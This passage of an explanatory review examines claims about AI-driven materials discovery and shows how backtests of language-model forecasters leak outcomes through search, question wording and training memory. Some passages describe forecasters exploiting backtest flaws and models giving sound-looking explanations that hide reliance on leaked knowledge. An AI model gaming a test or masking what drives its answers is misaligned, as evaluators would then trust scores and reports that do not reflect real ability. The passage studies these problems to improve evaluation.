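Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023) describe GNoME in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*. They generated candidates, many by substituting elements in known crystals, and used neural networks to predict their energies. They then ran DFT on the most promising ones and added the results to the training data. After six rounds, more than 80% of the structures the networks selected passed the DFT check, up from less than 6% at the start. The search found 2.2 million structures below the old hull, of which 381,000 were on the updated hull.

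The DFT checks were prospective in the sense that nobody had calculated those energies when the networks predicted them. They are good evidence that GNoME generalizes to new DFT calculations. It was accurate even for crystals with five or more elements, which the team had left out of the training data. But DFT can't confirm that a laboratory could make the crystals or that their atoms would be ordered.

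Merchant and colleagues used a time split to compare GNoME's predictions with laboratory results. GNoME's candidates came from databases as they stood in March 2021, and 736 of its structures matched crystals that other researchers had made independently. That is about 0.2% of the 381,000, but it is not a success rate, because hardly anyone had tried to make the others. The share of newly added compounds that GNoME had also found is more informative. Since March 2021, researchers had added 3,182 compositions to the Materials Project, a public database of DFT calculations. GNoME had found 2,202 of them and had the right structure for 91% of those, or about 63% of all the additions. However, the Materials Project also lists compounds that exist only as calculations, so some of these matches are between two calculations. A baseline would also help, because a program that just swapped similar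 elements in known crystals might have found many of the same compounds.

Cheetham and Seshadri picked ten random entries from GNoME's list of stable crystals and searched the ICSD for each structure. They found all ten, usually in a more symmetrical form and sometimes with different elements. In one entry, Hf₄Ir₈N₄NbZr₁₁, hafnium and zirconium are so similar that they would almost certainly share sites, and niobium probably would too. The entry would then have the same structure as a known compound of zirconium, iridium and nitrogen.

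Merchant and colleagues report 45,500 new structure types among the 381,000 crystals, so at least 12% of the crystals should have one. If exactly 12% did, a random sample of ten would contain none about 28% of the time. The sample is therefore too small to refute the claim, though some of the new types may be products of artificial ordering.

Cheetham and Seshadri's statistics on the whole list are stronger evidence. The four most common symmetry types in GNoME's list, which cover about a third of its entries, all lack a centre of symmetry. Only one of the 24 most common types in the ICSD lacks one, and it covers about 1% of entries. Real crystals are therefore much more symmetrical than GNoME's, which would be expected if many of the predictions are ordered versions of disordered compounds. GNoME's list also includes more than 18,000 compounds of promethium, actinium or protactinium, radioactive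 elements that are available only in tiny quantities.

Johannes Margraf, a computational chemist at the University of Bayreuth, and his colleagues estimated how many of the predictions this problem affects. They trained a model on experimentally measured structures to predict whether a compound will be disordered. According to a 2025 news feature in Nature, the model predicted that 80–84% of GNoME's stable compounds would be disordered in real life. This prediction also needs testing, but it agrees with the symmetry statistics.

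Google DeepMind told 404 Media's *Is Google's AI Actually Discovering 'Millions of New Materials?'* that it stood by all the paper's claims and had deliberately reused known structures with different elements. Ekin Dogus Cubuk, one of GNoME's lead researchers, later acknowledged in the Nature feature that many of the ordered structures will probably turn out to be disordered. He said the tool points to compounds that deserve more study. DeepMind also told Nature that GNoME's structures had helped guide the synthesis of several previously unknown caesium compounds. These compounds are better evidence than the 736 matches that GNoME is useful for discovery, because the predictions came first and chemists used them. Cheetham and Seshadri also think GNoME's overall compositions are credible and expect the list to contain some truly novel compounds, but their main complaint is that nobody has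 separated these from the rest.

### The A-Lab's 41 compounds

Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory built the A-Lab to make predicted compounds without human help. Software trained on tens of thousands of published papers generates a recipe, and robots mix and heat the powders. The lab then measures the product by powder X-ray diffraction, which produces a pattern of peaks that depends on how the atoms in the crystals are arranged. If the software does not identify the target compound as the main product, it adjusts the recipe. Chemistry World (2024) reports that the team originally claimed 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days, a success rate of 71%.

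The A-Lab team had chosen targets that the Materials Project marked as theoretical, meaning not in the ICSD. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) object in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* that the Materials Project contains no disordered compounds, so a known disordered compound can appear there as a theoretical ordered one. They examined the 36 products the A-Lab team had classed as full successes, including two made with human intervention. In 24 of them, the target was an ordered version of a known disordered compound, and there was no evidence of ordering in the data. In 18, the proposed structure fitted the X-ray pattern very badly. Three more were compounds other chemists had already reported. Leeman and colleagues concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials.

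For example, the A-Lab's Mg₃NiO₄ sample belonged to a familiar series of materials, the solid solutions of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide, which chemists have studied for years. The Materials Project had predicted a crystal with magnesium and nickel on separate sites, which should produce an extra X-ray peak at about 21°. The sample had no such peak, so the metals were probably mixed. In these solid solutions, the width of the repeating unit changes almost in proportion to composition, from 4.214 ångströms in pure magnesium oxide to 4.172 in pure nickel oxide. The sample's width was 4.203 ångströms, which implies about 26% nickel, close to the 25% in the recipe. This sample was one of the two successes that needed human intervention.

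In other cases, X-rays could not have settled the question. Tin and antimony scatter X-rays almost equally, so the ordered and disordered forms of one target, Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃, give nearly identical patterns. Chemists had already described the disordered form in the 1980s.

Leeman and colleagues had to reconstruct the X-ray data from published images, and they do not claim that their own fits are definitive. Other chemists had reported the three compounds they list as already known only after the snapshot of the ICSD behind the predictions. The compounds could not have been retrieved from that snapshot, which counts in the A-Lab's favor, but two of the three have very poor fits.

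Gerbrand Ceder, who co-led the A-Lab project, responded to early criticism in December 2023. According to Chemistry World, he supplied more data and agreed that a human could analyse the samples better, but said that the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory can do. He later told Nature that the A-Lab had made the claimed compounds without synthesis information for them, and that researchers normally count a disordered version of a predicted ordered compound as a success.

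In *Author Correction*, published in Nature in 2026, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues report that they reanalysed the X-ray patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of 40 successes, while the other four were inconclusive. Reviewers checked the new analysis. The team removed one more compound, Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, because it had been included in the training data by mistake. If that compound is also removed from the list of targets and only confirmed successes count, the success rate falls from 71% to 63%. The team also explains that "new" meant new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science".

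The correction and the critique are more compatible than they look, because if a disordered product counts as a success, the A-Lab can have made most of its targets without discovering anything new. The remaining claim is that the software produced working recipes for compounds for which it had no instructions, which would be a useful ability. But the software had been trained on tens of thousands of papers, and if some of them described how to make the disordered form or a close relative, many of the recipes may be near-neighbour successes. A fair test would report success separately for targets with and without such precedents in the literature.

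### MatterGen's hard oxide

MatterGen is a diffusion model, which starts from a random arrangement of atoms and refines it step by step into a crystal. Zeni and colleagues trained it on 607,683 structures with up to 20 atoms in the repeating unit. They then trained it further on smaller sets labelled with properties, so that a user could request a crystal with a particular value of a property.

For the laboratory test, the MatterGen team chose the bulk modulus, a measure of how strongly a material resists being squeezed from all sides. They generated 8,192 candidates for each of four target values, filtered these down to 75 and had experts choose four to make. One synthesis succeeded, producing a disordered version of TaCr₂O₆, an oxide of tantalum and chromium that MatterGen had generated for a target of 200 gigapascals (GPa). The team reported measuring 169 GPa, within 20% of the target.

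That figure is the highest of four measurements, which averaged 158 GPa, or 21% below the target. The team preferred the highest because the sample was a powder that probably contained gaps, and gaps would make it seem softer. This is reasonable, but the result is within 20% only if one accepts it. The measurement was also indirect. Pressing a small tip into the sample gives the Young's modulus *E*, or stiffness in one direction, and the bulk modulus is

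*K* = *E* ÷ 3(1 − 2ν)

where ν, Poisson's ratio, describes how much a material bulges sideways when squeezed. The team used a value of 0.30 from DFT. If the true ratio were 0.25, the 169 GPa would become 135.

Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, argues that the compound was not new. Chemists reported TaCrO₄, a disordered oxide with equal amounts of tantalum and chromium, in 1971, and others determined its structure in 1972. The structure that Zeni and colleagues published is the same one rotated by 90 degrees, with dimensions that differ by less than 1%. The reference data that Zeni and colleagues used to check for novelty included the disordered compound, and MatterGen's training data included three ordered versions of it.

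Juelsholt also reanalysed the sample's X-ray pattern. Zeni and colleagues had fitted it with atoms that did not vibrate, which is physically impossible and distorts the estimated composition. Using realistic vibrations, he found that tantalum made up 43% of the metal atoms, compared with 33% in MatterGen's prediction and 50% in the compound from 1971. The sample's composition was therefore slightly closer to that of the old compound than to the predicted one. He cautions that his figure could be off because the details of the instrument are unknown, but it changed little when he varied his assumptions.

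MatterGen's TaCr₂O₆ is best described as a near-neighbour success. Nobody had reported that exact composition before, so this is not retrieval in the strictest sense. But it lies within a known solid solution that runs from pure chromium oxide to about 65% tantalum, and MatterGen had trained on close relatives. The known compound has a bulk modulus of 181 GPa, so anyone who had looked it up would have come closer to the 200 GPa target than MatterGen did.

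Juelsholt's criticism of how MatterGen handles hardness is less convincing. He argues that a model that could predict the hardest oxide of tantalum and chromium should have proposed TaCrO₄ or something very close to it, such as a 52 to 48 ratio of the two metals. But the team had asked for 200 GPa rather than the maximum, and their filter was meant to remove known compounds. MatterGen was also trained on repeating units of at most 20 atoms. In this kind of oxide, that leaves room for six metal atoms, so the model probably could not generate a 52 to 48 ratio.

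Juelsholt did not contact Zeni and colleagues before publishing. They had anticipated part of the problem in their paper, where they described the product as disordered and warned that structures they counted as distinct could be alloys of different proportions. Juelsholt found no other published MatterGen compound that chemists had already reported, apart from some iron oxides that Zeni and colleagues had flagged as probably disordered.

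Broader evidence also suggests that MatterGen can generate materials with a chosen property. Among the candidates for the four target values, Zeni and colleagues found 101 that matched experimentally known compounds missing from the training data. They used DFT to calculate the bulk modulus of 95 of these, and the average error relative to the target was 23 GPa. This is a retrodiction, checked by calculation instead of measurement, and the known compounds may have had relatives in the training data, but it covers 95 compounds instead of the one tested in the laboratory.

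### A confirmed prediction can still be a copy

A laboratory can confirm that a compound exists, but this does not show that the model worked it out. Known compounds exist by definition, and they are usually easier to make because the conditions for making them also exist. Mistaking them for new ones therefore raises the success rate. Suppose that two-thirds of a laboratory's targets are known compounds in disguise and that it makes 90% of these, but only 30% of the truly new ones. Its overall success rate would be 70%, and readers would greatly overestimate its chances with a new compound. (These rates are invented. Nobody has measured them for the A-Lab.)

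Whether a material counts as new depends partly on the definition. A solid solution contains endless compositions that no one has made, most of them of no interest. Juelsholt would count one as new only if it involves an unexplored combination or region, or if its exact composition matters for a useful property. Leeman and colleagues ask anyone who claims a new material to explain how it differs from known ones. If the only difference is that the atoms are ordered, the researchers have to show that the ordering is real. Leeman and colleagues also ask them to try to explain the X-ray pattern with known compounds first, and to claim a new one only if that fails.

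Software can help check whether a material is new. *Geographic-style maps with a local novelty distance* describes an automatic search that found close matches in the ICSD for all 43 of the A-Lab's full and partial successes within seconds. The match for Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, the compound that the correction removed, was a zinc chromium oxide with chromium in place of the iron. Researchers could also use the distance to the nearest known crystal to sort their results by similarity, as Škrinjar and colleagues did for drug molecules. But an automatic check can fail. Zeni and colleagues built a matching program to handle disorder and compared their structures with 117,652 disordered crystals, yet TaCr₂O₆ still passed as new. Juelsholt attributes this to the many equivalent ways of describing one crystal. The difference in composition may also have been enough to prevent a match.

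He concludes that a person has to inspect each result, which will be hard to sustain. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* reports that the A-Lab now works through experiments about 100 times as fast as a human researcher.

### Simple methods as a baseline

Szymanski and Bartel (2025), who had both worked on the A-Lab paper, compared four AI models with two simple methods in *Establishing baselines for generative discovery of inorganic crystals*. One simple method puts random elements into known structures and keeps the results whose electric charges can balance. The other, ion exchange, replaces elements in a stable compound with similar ones, for example turning CaTiO₃ into SrTiO₃. For each method, they took 500 structures that were not in the Materials Project and calculated their energies with DFT. They counted a structure as stable only if it was on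 or below the hull.

| Method | Stable | Median energy above hull (eV per atom) | New structure type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random elements | 1.4% | 0.409 | 0% |
| Ion exchange | 9.2% | 0.085 | 0% |
| CrystaLLM | 2.4% | 0.442 | 1.0% |
| CDVAE | 1.8% | 0.207 | 8.2% |
| FTCP | 2.0% | 0.205 | 1.8% |
| MatterGen | 3.0% | 0.188 | 7.2% |

Ion exchange had a success rate of 9.2%, about three times that of MatterGen, the best of the AI models. MatterGen was retrained on a smaller dataset to make the comparison fair, and with more data its rate rose to 5.4%. The AI models differed from one another by only a few structures, which is too few to rank them.

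These figures are far below the 38% that MatterGen's developers had reported for stable, unique and new structures, mainly because they used the looser cutoff of 0.1 eV. The novelty rule is weak because a structure missing from the Materials Project may be a known disordered compound, and many of the ion-exchange products closely resemble known ones. Ion exchange does best because staying close to known compounds is a good way to find stable crystals. Scoring a model on stability alone would therefore reward it for proposing close variants of known compounds.

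The four AI models generated about 91 structures of new types, which the simple methods cannot produce, but none was stable. At the models' usual success rates, only about two would have been stable, so finding none could easily be due to chance.

AI was better than ion exchange at generating materials with a target property when it had enough training data. Szymanski and Bartel first targeted a band gap, which governs how a material conducts electricity and absorbs light, near 3 eV. The AI model FTCP came within 0.5 eV in 61% of cases, compared with 37% for ion exchange. For a bulk modulus of at least 300 GPa, where training examples are scarce, FTCP succeeded in 9.2% of cases and ion exchange in 8.6%. Random structures filtered by a neural network did better than either, at 15.4%. Szymanski and Bartel did not test MatterGen on these tasks.

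### Blind tests of organic crystals

Since 1999 the Cambridge Crystallographic Data Centre, which maintains the main database of organic crystal structures, has run blind tests of crystal structure prediction that are much like CASP. The tests use organic crystal structures that laboratories have not yet published. Competitors receive each molecule's chemical diagram and submit lists of predicted crystal structures.

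This design avoids much of the trouble with GNoME, the A-Lab and MatterGen. Competitors can't improve their scores by proposing easy compounds, because the organisers choose the targets, and predictions are checked against the measured structure. New compounds are also easier to recognise among organic crystals. Susan Latturner, a chemist at Florida State University, told Chemistry World that changing the composition of a molecular compound alters its crystal structure in an obvious way, while an inorganic solid can take in other elements and keep the same structure.

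The tests, however, only measure how well a method predicts the way a given molecule will pack into a crystal. A good score does not show that the method can find useful compounds that nobody has thought of. In the seventh test, published in 2024, many groups found the observed structures of a small, flexible farm chemical, but few succeeded with the more complex targets. Two groups also correctly predicted that a crystal would be disordered, which no one had done before in these tests.

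## Language models asked to "predict" events that have already happened

Organisers of crystal and protein contests can ask a laboratory to withhold a structure until everyone has predicted it, but researchers testing whether a language model can forecast world events cannot keep the outcomes secret. They have to ask about the future and wait, or run a backtest on events that are already over. Waiting can take months or years, so many researchers have chosen backtests.

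### The superhuman forecaster of 2024

In September 2024 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, announced a forecasting bot called FiveThirtyNine. *Superhuman Automated Forecasting* (Phan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes how the bot used OpenAI's GPT-4o to search for news, list reasons for and against an event, and estimate its probability. The researchers tested it on 177 past questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast public events. The bot's accuracy was 87.7% (±1.4 points), and the Metaculus crowd's was 87.0%. They reasoned that crowds of experienced forecasters are mostly superhuman, so a bot that matches one is superhuman too.

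The team thought the bot could not know the answers because they took GPT-4o's training cutoff to be October 2023 and limited the bot's searches to articles published before a certain date. Critics soon challenged both reasons. One of the test questions was whether Israel would attack Iran before May 2024. In *AI forecasting bots incoming*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a reader searched Google for "Israel attack on Iran" and excluded results dated after 1 October 2023. The top result was dated August 2022 but included updates from 19 April 2024. The date in the page's code was also in 2022, so as far as the reader could tell, the bot's software would have accepted the article.

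Danny Halawi, who had led an earlier study of AI forecasting, reran the bot's code on 324 questions that all opened after November 2023. He used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0), averaged over all questions. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. The bot scored 0.195, much worse than the crowd's 0.141. Halawi reported this informally, and one commenter wanted someone else to check it. But his rerun was also a backtest, and any leaks in it should have helped the bot.

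FutureSearch's *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting*, by Nikos Bosse and colleagues, added that the bot had beaten the crowd only after a statistical adjustment to its probabilities. According to *AI forecasting in 2026 what 11 analyses say* (2026), a review by Metaculus, the bot's Brier score was 0.0999 before the adjustment and 0.0934 after it, compared with 0.0952 for the crowd, whose forecasts were not adjusted. FutureSearch sells AI forecasting and declared a conflict of interest, since a simple bot that beat people would make much of the company's work obsolete.

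FutureSearch also criticised three other papers for overstating how well AI forecasters compared with people. It thought Halawi's earlier study was by far the best of the three. In that study, the system scored 0.179 and the crowd 0.149. Nobody measured how much leakage had added to FiveThirtyNine's original score, but the evidence was too weak to justify the word "superhuman". In the LessWrong discussion, a member of the Metaculus team invited the developers to enter the bot in a live contest and offered to pay to run it.

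### Questions that reveal their answers

The following year, Daniel Paleka and colleagues catalogued the ways a backtest can go wrong in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*. Including a question in a backtest can itself reveal the answer. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. A forecaster given this question in a 2025 backtest can answer it without knowing anything about her health. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the answer is already known in 2025, it must be "no".

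Paleka and colleagues use the term "logical leakage" for cases where the answer to a question can be deduced from the fact that it has already been settled. The dataset from Halawi's study contained only questions settled by January 2024. One asked whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036, and the only answer anyone could have confirmed by then was "yes". At least 3.8% of the questions in that dataset had this fault, as did at least 10% of those in another dataset, PROPHET.

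On a faulty question, a forecaster who would otherwise say 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25, while one who spots the flaw scores 0. By this rough calculation, if 3.8% of questions are faulty, spotting the flaw improves the average score by about 0.01, which is less than the 0.03 gap between Halawi's system and the crowd. If 10% are faulty, the average improves by 0.025, which could reverse a close result. A forecaster can exploit the flaw only if it realises that it is in a backtest. Testers can prevent the problem by including only questions whose answer they could already have confirmed, whatever it turned out to be.

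To get enough questions about past events, some researchers have a language model write them from news articles. News reports are mostly about things that happened, so the answers lean towards "yes", and the questions contain details that nobody would have thought to ask about in advance. One dataset includes a question about whether someone will discover a body in a trash can on a particular block of a named Detroit street within a few days.

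Paleka and colleagues tested how well a model could predict answers from the wording of the questions alone. They trained DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021, on the earlier questions in this dataset and tested it on the later ones, without giving it any news articles. They balanced the yes/no questions so that always giving the same answer would score 50%. DeBERTa got over 80% of them right. It also got up to 80% right on questions with four options, where guessing would score 25%. DeBERTa could not have read about these events, so it had probably learned which kinds of wording go with which answers. On questions from Metaculus and the prediction market Manifold, it scored only 55% and 59%.

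Researchers can partly fix this by adding altered copies of each question with the opposite answer, but the odd details remain. Some questions will also be missing. A forecaster in 2024 might reasonably have been asked about a company's revenue in late 2025. If the company closed in early 2025, the answer is zero, but researchers will have few later articles about it from which to write the question.

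### Searching the past with a modern search engine

Forecasting systems usually need to search for news, and search engines can restrict results by date. The results can still contain later information, as the updated article about Iran did. Pages can also carry recent comments, advertisements or sidebars, and a search engine may have the wrong date. Paleka and colleagues found a page dated 14 January 2024 that mentioned the Nobel Peace Prize for Nihon Hidankyo, a group of atomic bomb survivors. The Nobel committee announced the prize that October.

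The order of search results can leak information even when every page predates the event being predicted. A search for "wuhan" limited to before December 2018 prominently returned the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the COVID-19 pandemic. A search for "jan 6" limited to before 2020 returned an article about how the US Electoral College works, although few people connected that date with American politics until the attack on the Capitol in 2021. The top result for that search was misdated.

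The researchers could not see how the search engine ranked pages, so they call the subtler cases strong suspicions. They compared searches for two dates, both limited to pages from before 2022. The search for "October 7" returned articles about conflict in the Middle East, although Hamas did not attack Israel on that date until 2023. The search for "June 18" returned mostly neutral pages about the day and nothing about the Battle of Waterloo, which took place on that date in 1815.

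A low rate of leakage per page can still affect many questions. The developers of AIA Forecaster, a system that they said matched top human forecasters in a backtest, found leaks in 1.65% of its search results, according to *AI forecasting in 2026 what 11 analyses say*. If a system read 50 results for each question and leaks were independent, it would see at least one leak on 56% of questions. (The 50 is invented, and many leaks would not give away the answer.)

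Filtering out pages that mention later events helps, but it can also distort the test. A page updated after the event may originally have argued for the wrong outcome. The filter removes the whole page, so the forecaster never sees an argument that might have misled it at the time.

### What the model remembers

Turning off search does not help if the model learned the outcome in training. Halawi pointed out that GPT-4o had learned that Mike Johnson became Speaker of the US House of Representatives in late October 2023, an event that was also the subject of a question in the Metaculus data. Paleka and colleagues asked GPT-4o when President Biden had met President Xi in 2023, and it replied that it had no record of a meeting. When they changed its standing instructions to say that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They could not confirm that this was a leak,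 because newspapers had been discussing a November visit since October and the model could have guessed the day.

Testing only on events from after a model's release avoids this problem but leaves fewer and fewer events to test on. Developers are moving cutoffs closer to release dates and replacing models sooner, so a backtest of a leading model can cover only a few months.

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that a drop in scores after the cutoff, the usual sign of leakage, can occur without any leakage. They tested five leading models on questions settled at least 30 days after the models' documented cutoffs, so no model could have memorized an answer. When they split each model's questions into an earlier and a later half, four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier half. This is probably because a model knows more about the background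 to events that happen soon after its cutoff. Such knowledge is legitimate, but it fades with time much as leaked answers would.

A steady score does not prove that a test is clean either, since the later questions may be easier. Zhang and Stadie prove that scores alone cannot establish whether a test is clean. A model with a Brier score of 0.15 on questions from before its cutoff might have scored 0.15 without leaks, or anything worse, up to the maximum of 1. Adding more questions would not narrow this range, because the results do not measure how the model would have done without the leaked information.

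Even a vague memory of the outcome can improve a score a lot. Zhang and Stadie model a leaky forecast as a mixture of the honest forecast and the true outcome:

leaky forecast = (1 − *w*) × honest forecast + *w* × outcome

Here *w* is the weight of the leaked information, from 0 to 1. Leakage multiplies the honest error by 1 − *w*, and so multiplies the squared error by (1 − *w*)². The table shows the effect for an event that happened and that an honest forecaster would have given a 40% chance.

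| Weight of the leak (*w*) | Forecast | Brier score | Share of the maximum benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 0.36 | 0% |
| 0.3 | 58% | 0.18 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 0.09 | 75% |
| 1 | 100% | 0 | 100% |

Having seen the outcome in training helps a model most on surprising events, because a forecast made without that knowledge would have been furthest off. Good forecasting would also be most impressive on these events.

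To test this, Zhang and Stadie further trained two copies of the open model Qwen3.5-35B, one on news-style documents that stated the outcomes of certain forecasting questions and the other on the same documents with the outcomes removed. Training on an outcome once improved the Brier score by about 0.01, and training on it 64 times improved the score by 0.063. There was no benefit on questions whose outcomes appeared in neither set of documents. The experiment used one model and a light form of training, so the size of the effect may differ for a leading model. Still, the gain from training on an outcome once is several times the 0.0018 margin by which FiveThirtyNine's adjusted forecasts beat the crowd.

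### Testing for foreknowledge

A more direct test is to look for knowledge that a forecaster could not have had at the time. In *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, Sarkar and Vafa (2024) gave Meta's Llama 2 extracts from 1,000 company earnings calls held between September and November 2019. They told the model to predict each company's risks for 2020 using only information available up to the call. The term "COVID-19" did not exist when the calls took place, but it appeared in 6.8% of the answers.

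They also gave the model biographies of the two leading candidates in 732 elections to the US House of Representatives and asked who was more likely to win. It picked the winner 70–80% of the time even when the margin was between 0.5% and 2%. Political scientists often treat such close results as practically random. The model's success is evidence that it remembered the results only if that assumption holds, so it is less conclusive than the appearance of a word that had not yet been invented.

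Both tests can reveal leakage, but passing them does not rule it out. A model's forecasts might reflect the pandemic even if it never writes "COVID-19". Sarkar and Vafa found signs of this when they ran the same test on calls from 2018. The model mentioned a pandemic, a disease outbreak or supply chains in 19.7% of its predictions for 2019 and 26.6% of those for 2020.

In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), of Russia's central bank, looked for this hidden foreknowledge to find out whether economists could trust backtests of language models. In one example, they told a model that it was May 2005 and gave it the current US interest rate, economic growth and inflation. They told it to use no other knowledge from after May 2002 and to forecast the interest rate a year ahead. They then repeated the prompt with the same figures and instruction, but changed the date to February 2030.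 A model that followed the instruction should make about the same forecast both times, because it would be using only the figures and general economic knowledge.

They ran this test for 80 dates between 2005 and 2025 on three open models, Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1, collecting 100 forecasts for each version. All three models failed the test for interest rates, inflation and growth. The forecasts differed most around the financial crisis of 2007–2009 and the pandemic of 2020. For example, given figures from November 2008, the models forecast lower growth, inflation and interest rates under the real date than under the fake date in 2030. They usually interpreted the figures as the start of a recession under the 2008 date, but emphasized inflation more under the 2030 date.

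A difference between the forecasts does not prove that the model used later information. The date could affect the forecast for some other reason, or the model could wrongly treat the forecast date as the cutoff for the information it may use. Eliseev and Seleznev checked the first possibility by comparing forecasts for different future dates, for which the model could have no relevant information. These forecasts also differed somewhat, but usually by much less than the forecasts made with real and fake dates.

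Another version of the test let the model use everything up to the forecast date. The models failed this too, but some difference is legitimate here, since a forecaster in May 2021 would know about the pandemic. That difference is still a problem for anyone using the backtest to judge future performance, because a model knows a great deal about the background to events in its training data and will not have that knowledge when it forecasts next year's economy.

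Zhang and Stadie tested newer models by looking for a sudden drop in performance at the training cutoff. Forecasting ability should change gradually, but a model's memory of outcomes stops at the cutoff, so a sharp drop there suggests leakage. They found such a drop for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 when they compared its backtest with forecasts that related OpenAI models had made before the events. GPT-5.5's advantage over those forecasts was 0.078 Brier points larger just before its December 2025 cutoff than just after. The estimate relies on only 60 questions from before the cutoff, and a comparison with other companies' models gave a smaller difference that could be due to chance. That second comparison also found no significant drop for GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V3.1 or Kimi-K2.6, but it could reliably detect only large leaks, of at least 0.05 to 0.11 Brier points.

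### Telling a model to forget

Many backtests instruct the model to ignore everything after a chosen date, which has some effect. When Sarkar and Vafa removed the instruction, mentions of "COVID-19" rose from 6.8% to 12.2%. The instruction therefore prevented almost half of the most obvious leaks, but researchers have no way to know how many subtler ones remained.

An instruction does not remove information from the model's weights, so that information can still affect the answer. The model's explanation may not reveal this. With the figures from November 2008, DeepSeek-V3.1 often gave sensible economic reasons for expecting a recession and did not mention later events. Eliseev and Seleznev began to doubt these reasons only because the model weighed the same figures differently for 2030. The leak was sometimes obvious, as in another test when Qwen3 was asked for a forecast as of August 2008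 and referred to the collapse in oil prices in late 2008 and early 2009.

Hiding names and dates is not reliable either. Sarkar and Vafa removed company names from investor calls and asked GPT-4 to identify the companies. GPT-4 was right 70% of the time, and 61% of the time when they also removed product names. Removing more would make identification harder, but it would also take away information that an honest forecaster needs. For example, "slow and steady" might mean something different from a manufacturer than from a technology company.

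### Saving the documents in advance

The problem with search is easier to fix, because researchers can save the documents before the event. FutureSearch's *Backtesting with LLMs* describes software agents that collect 10,000 to 20,000 web pages for each question while the outcome is still unknown. Forecasting systems can later search only these pages. Nobody can update the saved pages, and later news cannot affect which ones the agents collect. The researchers also have to choose the questions in advance, so they cannot write them around known outcomes. The first set had about 150 questions and the second 1,500.

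This takes nearly as much planning as a live test, but researchers can reuse the collection to test many versions of a system. They still need a model whose training ended before the events. FutureSearch says this limits its backtests to a few months, because going back a year or more would require an older and much weaker model.

For *Hindcast*, Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026) retrospectively built an archive of about 18 million posts and comments from monthly copies of the discussion site Reddit, covering January 2024 to January 2026. For each question, the software returns only posts written before a chosen moment. The questions come from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on events, so researchers can compare a model's forecast with the market price at that moment.

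They tested nine open models on 216 questions, first without the archive and then with it. The archive improved the Brier score of eight models. Qwen3-32B had the largest percentage improvement, 23%, from 0.234 to 0.179. About half of the correct answers were "yes", and a forecast of 50% on every question would have scored 0.25. Five of the nine models did worse than that without the archive, and three still did with it. These were fairly small models, so the results are weak evidence of how the best systems of 2026 would perform.

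Searching the archive made forecasts worse on some topics. Most of the entertainment questions asked whether a song would reach number one in the US charts, and the answer was nearly always "no". Models without the archive tended to predict "no" and were usually right. Models with the archive found excited posts from fans and treated them as evidence for "yes".

*Hindcast* prevents leaks through search well, but its choice of questions introduces another leak. Ye and colleagues used a language model to judge how strongly the Reddit posts supported the outcome that had occurred, and kept only questions with strong evidence. This probably favours questions where the posts pointed to the right answer, so the archive may help less with ordinary questions. The judge, Qwen3-32B, was also the model that scored best with the archive, and it may have had an advantage on questions chosen for evidence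 it found convincing.

The archive also doesn't stop a model from remembering outcomes it saw in training. This was not a concern for the nine models, which were all older than the test period. A model trained on text from 2026 might remember many of the outcomes, so researchers would have to test it on later questions.

### Models that stop at a chosen date

To keep a model from relying on memory of the events, researchers can train it only on text from before they happened. Sarkar and Vafa list several historical models, including one whose training text ends in 1914 and another that covers English from 1450 to 1950. Ye and colleagues mention two from 2026: DatedGPT, a family of models with training data divided by year, and Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model with a 1930 cutoff. With such a model, a researcher could run a backtest over decades instead of months.

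The texts have to be chosen without knowledge from after the cutoff, as well as written before it. Sarkar and Vafa give the example of a collection of old financial news that covers only companies that went on to survive. Small companies are more likely than large ones to close after a bad year, so the small companies in the collection would be unusually successful. A model trained on it would be too optimistic about small companies, even if every article predated the cutoff. Any later training that teaches the model to answer questions also has to be free of knowledge from after the cutoff.

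The greater difficulty is that a date-limited model is not the one people want to evaluate. Training a large model for every date would be extremely expensive, and Eliseev and Seleznev write that the studies they know of used models several orders of magnitude smaller than modern ones. If a small model with a 1930 cutoff forecast the following decade well, this would be good evidence that training on text can produce foresight, but it would not show how much of a leading model's backtest score came from memory. Zhang and Stadie's comparison of two copies of Qwen comes closer to showing this, because the copies differed mainly in whether they had read the outcomes.

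### When a backtest is good enough

With backtests, a developer can compare ten ways of searching for news on the same thousand questions in an afternoon, while a live test of each might take months. Some systems whose developers relied on backtests have later done well on live questions. *AI forecasting in 2026 what 11 analyses say* gives the example of Foresight-32B, which reached first place in a live sports forecasting ranking. However, developers who did not use backtests have also stayed competitive, so it is unclear how much backtests helped.

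A backtest is most reliable for comparing two versions of a system that use the same underlying model. Both versions then rely on the same training data, and if they also search the same saved documents, most leaks should affect them about equally. The comparison can still mislead if one version is better at finding or using leaked information, and a developer who keeps whichever version scores best may be selecting for that ability. Paleka and colleagues similarly argue that rankings in general remain valid despite a flaw in the questions only if all the systems exploit it to a similar extent.

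Comparing models with different training cutoffs is riskier because the newer model may remember more outcomes and will know more about recent events. If every question dates from after both models' release, neither can remember the answers, but the newer one still has more recent knowledge. That advantage matters to someone choosing a model to use today, but it does not show that the newer model reasons better about the future.

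Claims that a system matches or beats people need the most care because a few leaks could often explain the margin. A backtest can support such a claim if people wrote the questions and saved the documents before the outcomes, and if all the events happened after the model's release. The system must also have no access to the human forecasts it is compared with, since it could copy them. Few backtests meet all these conditions, and Paleka and colleagues recommend testing the finished system on live questions.

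## Live forecasting tournaments for AI systems

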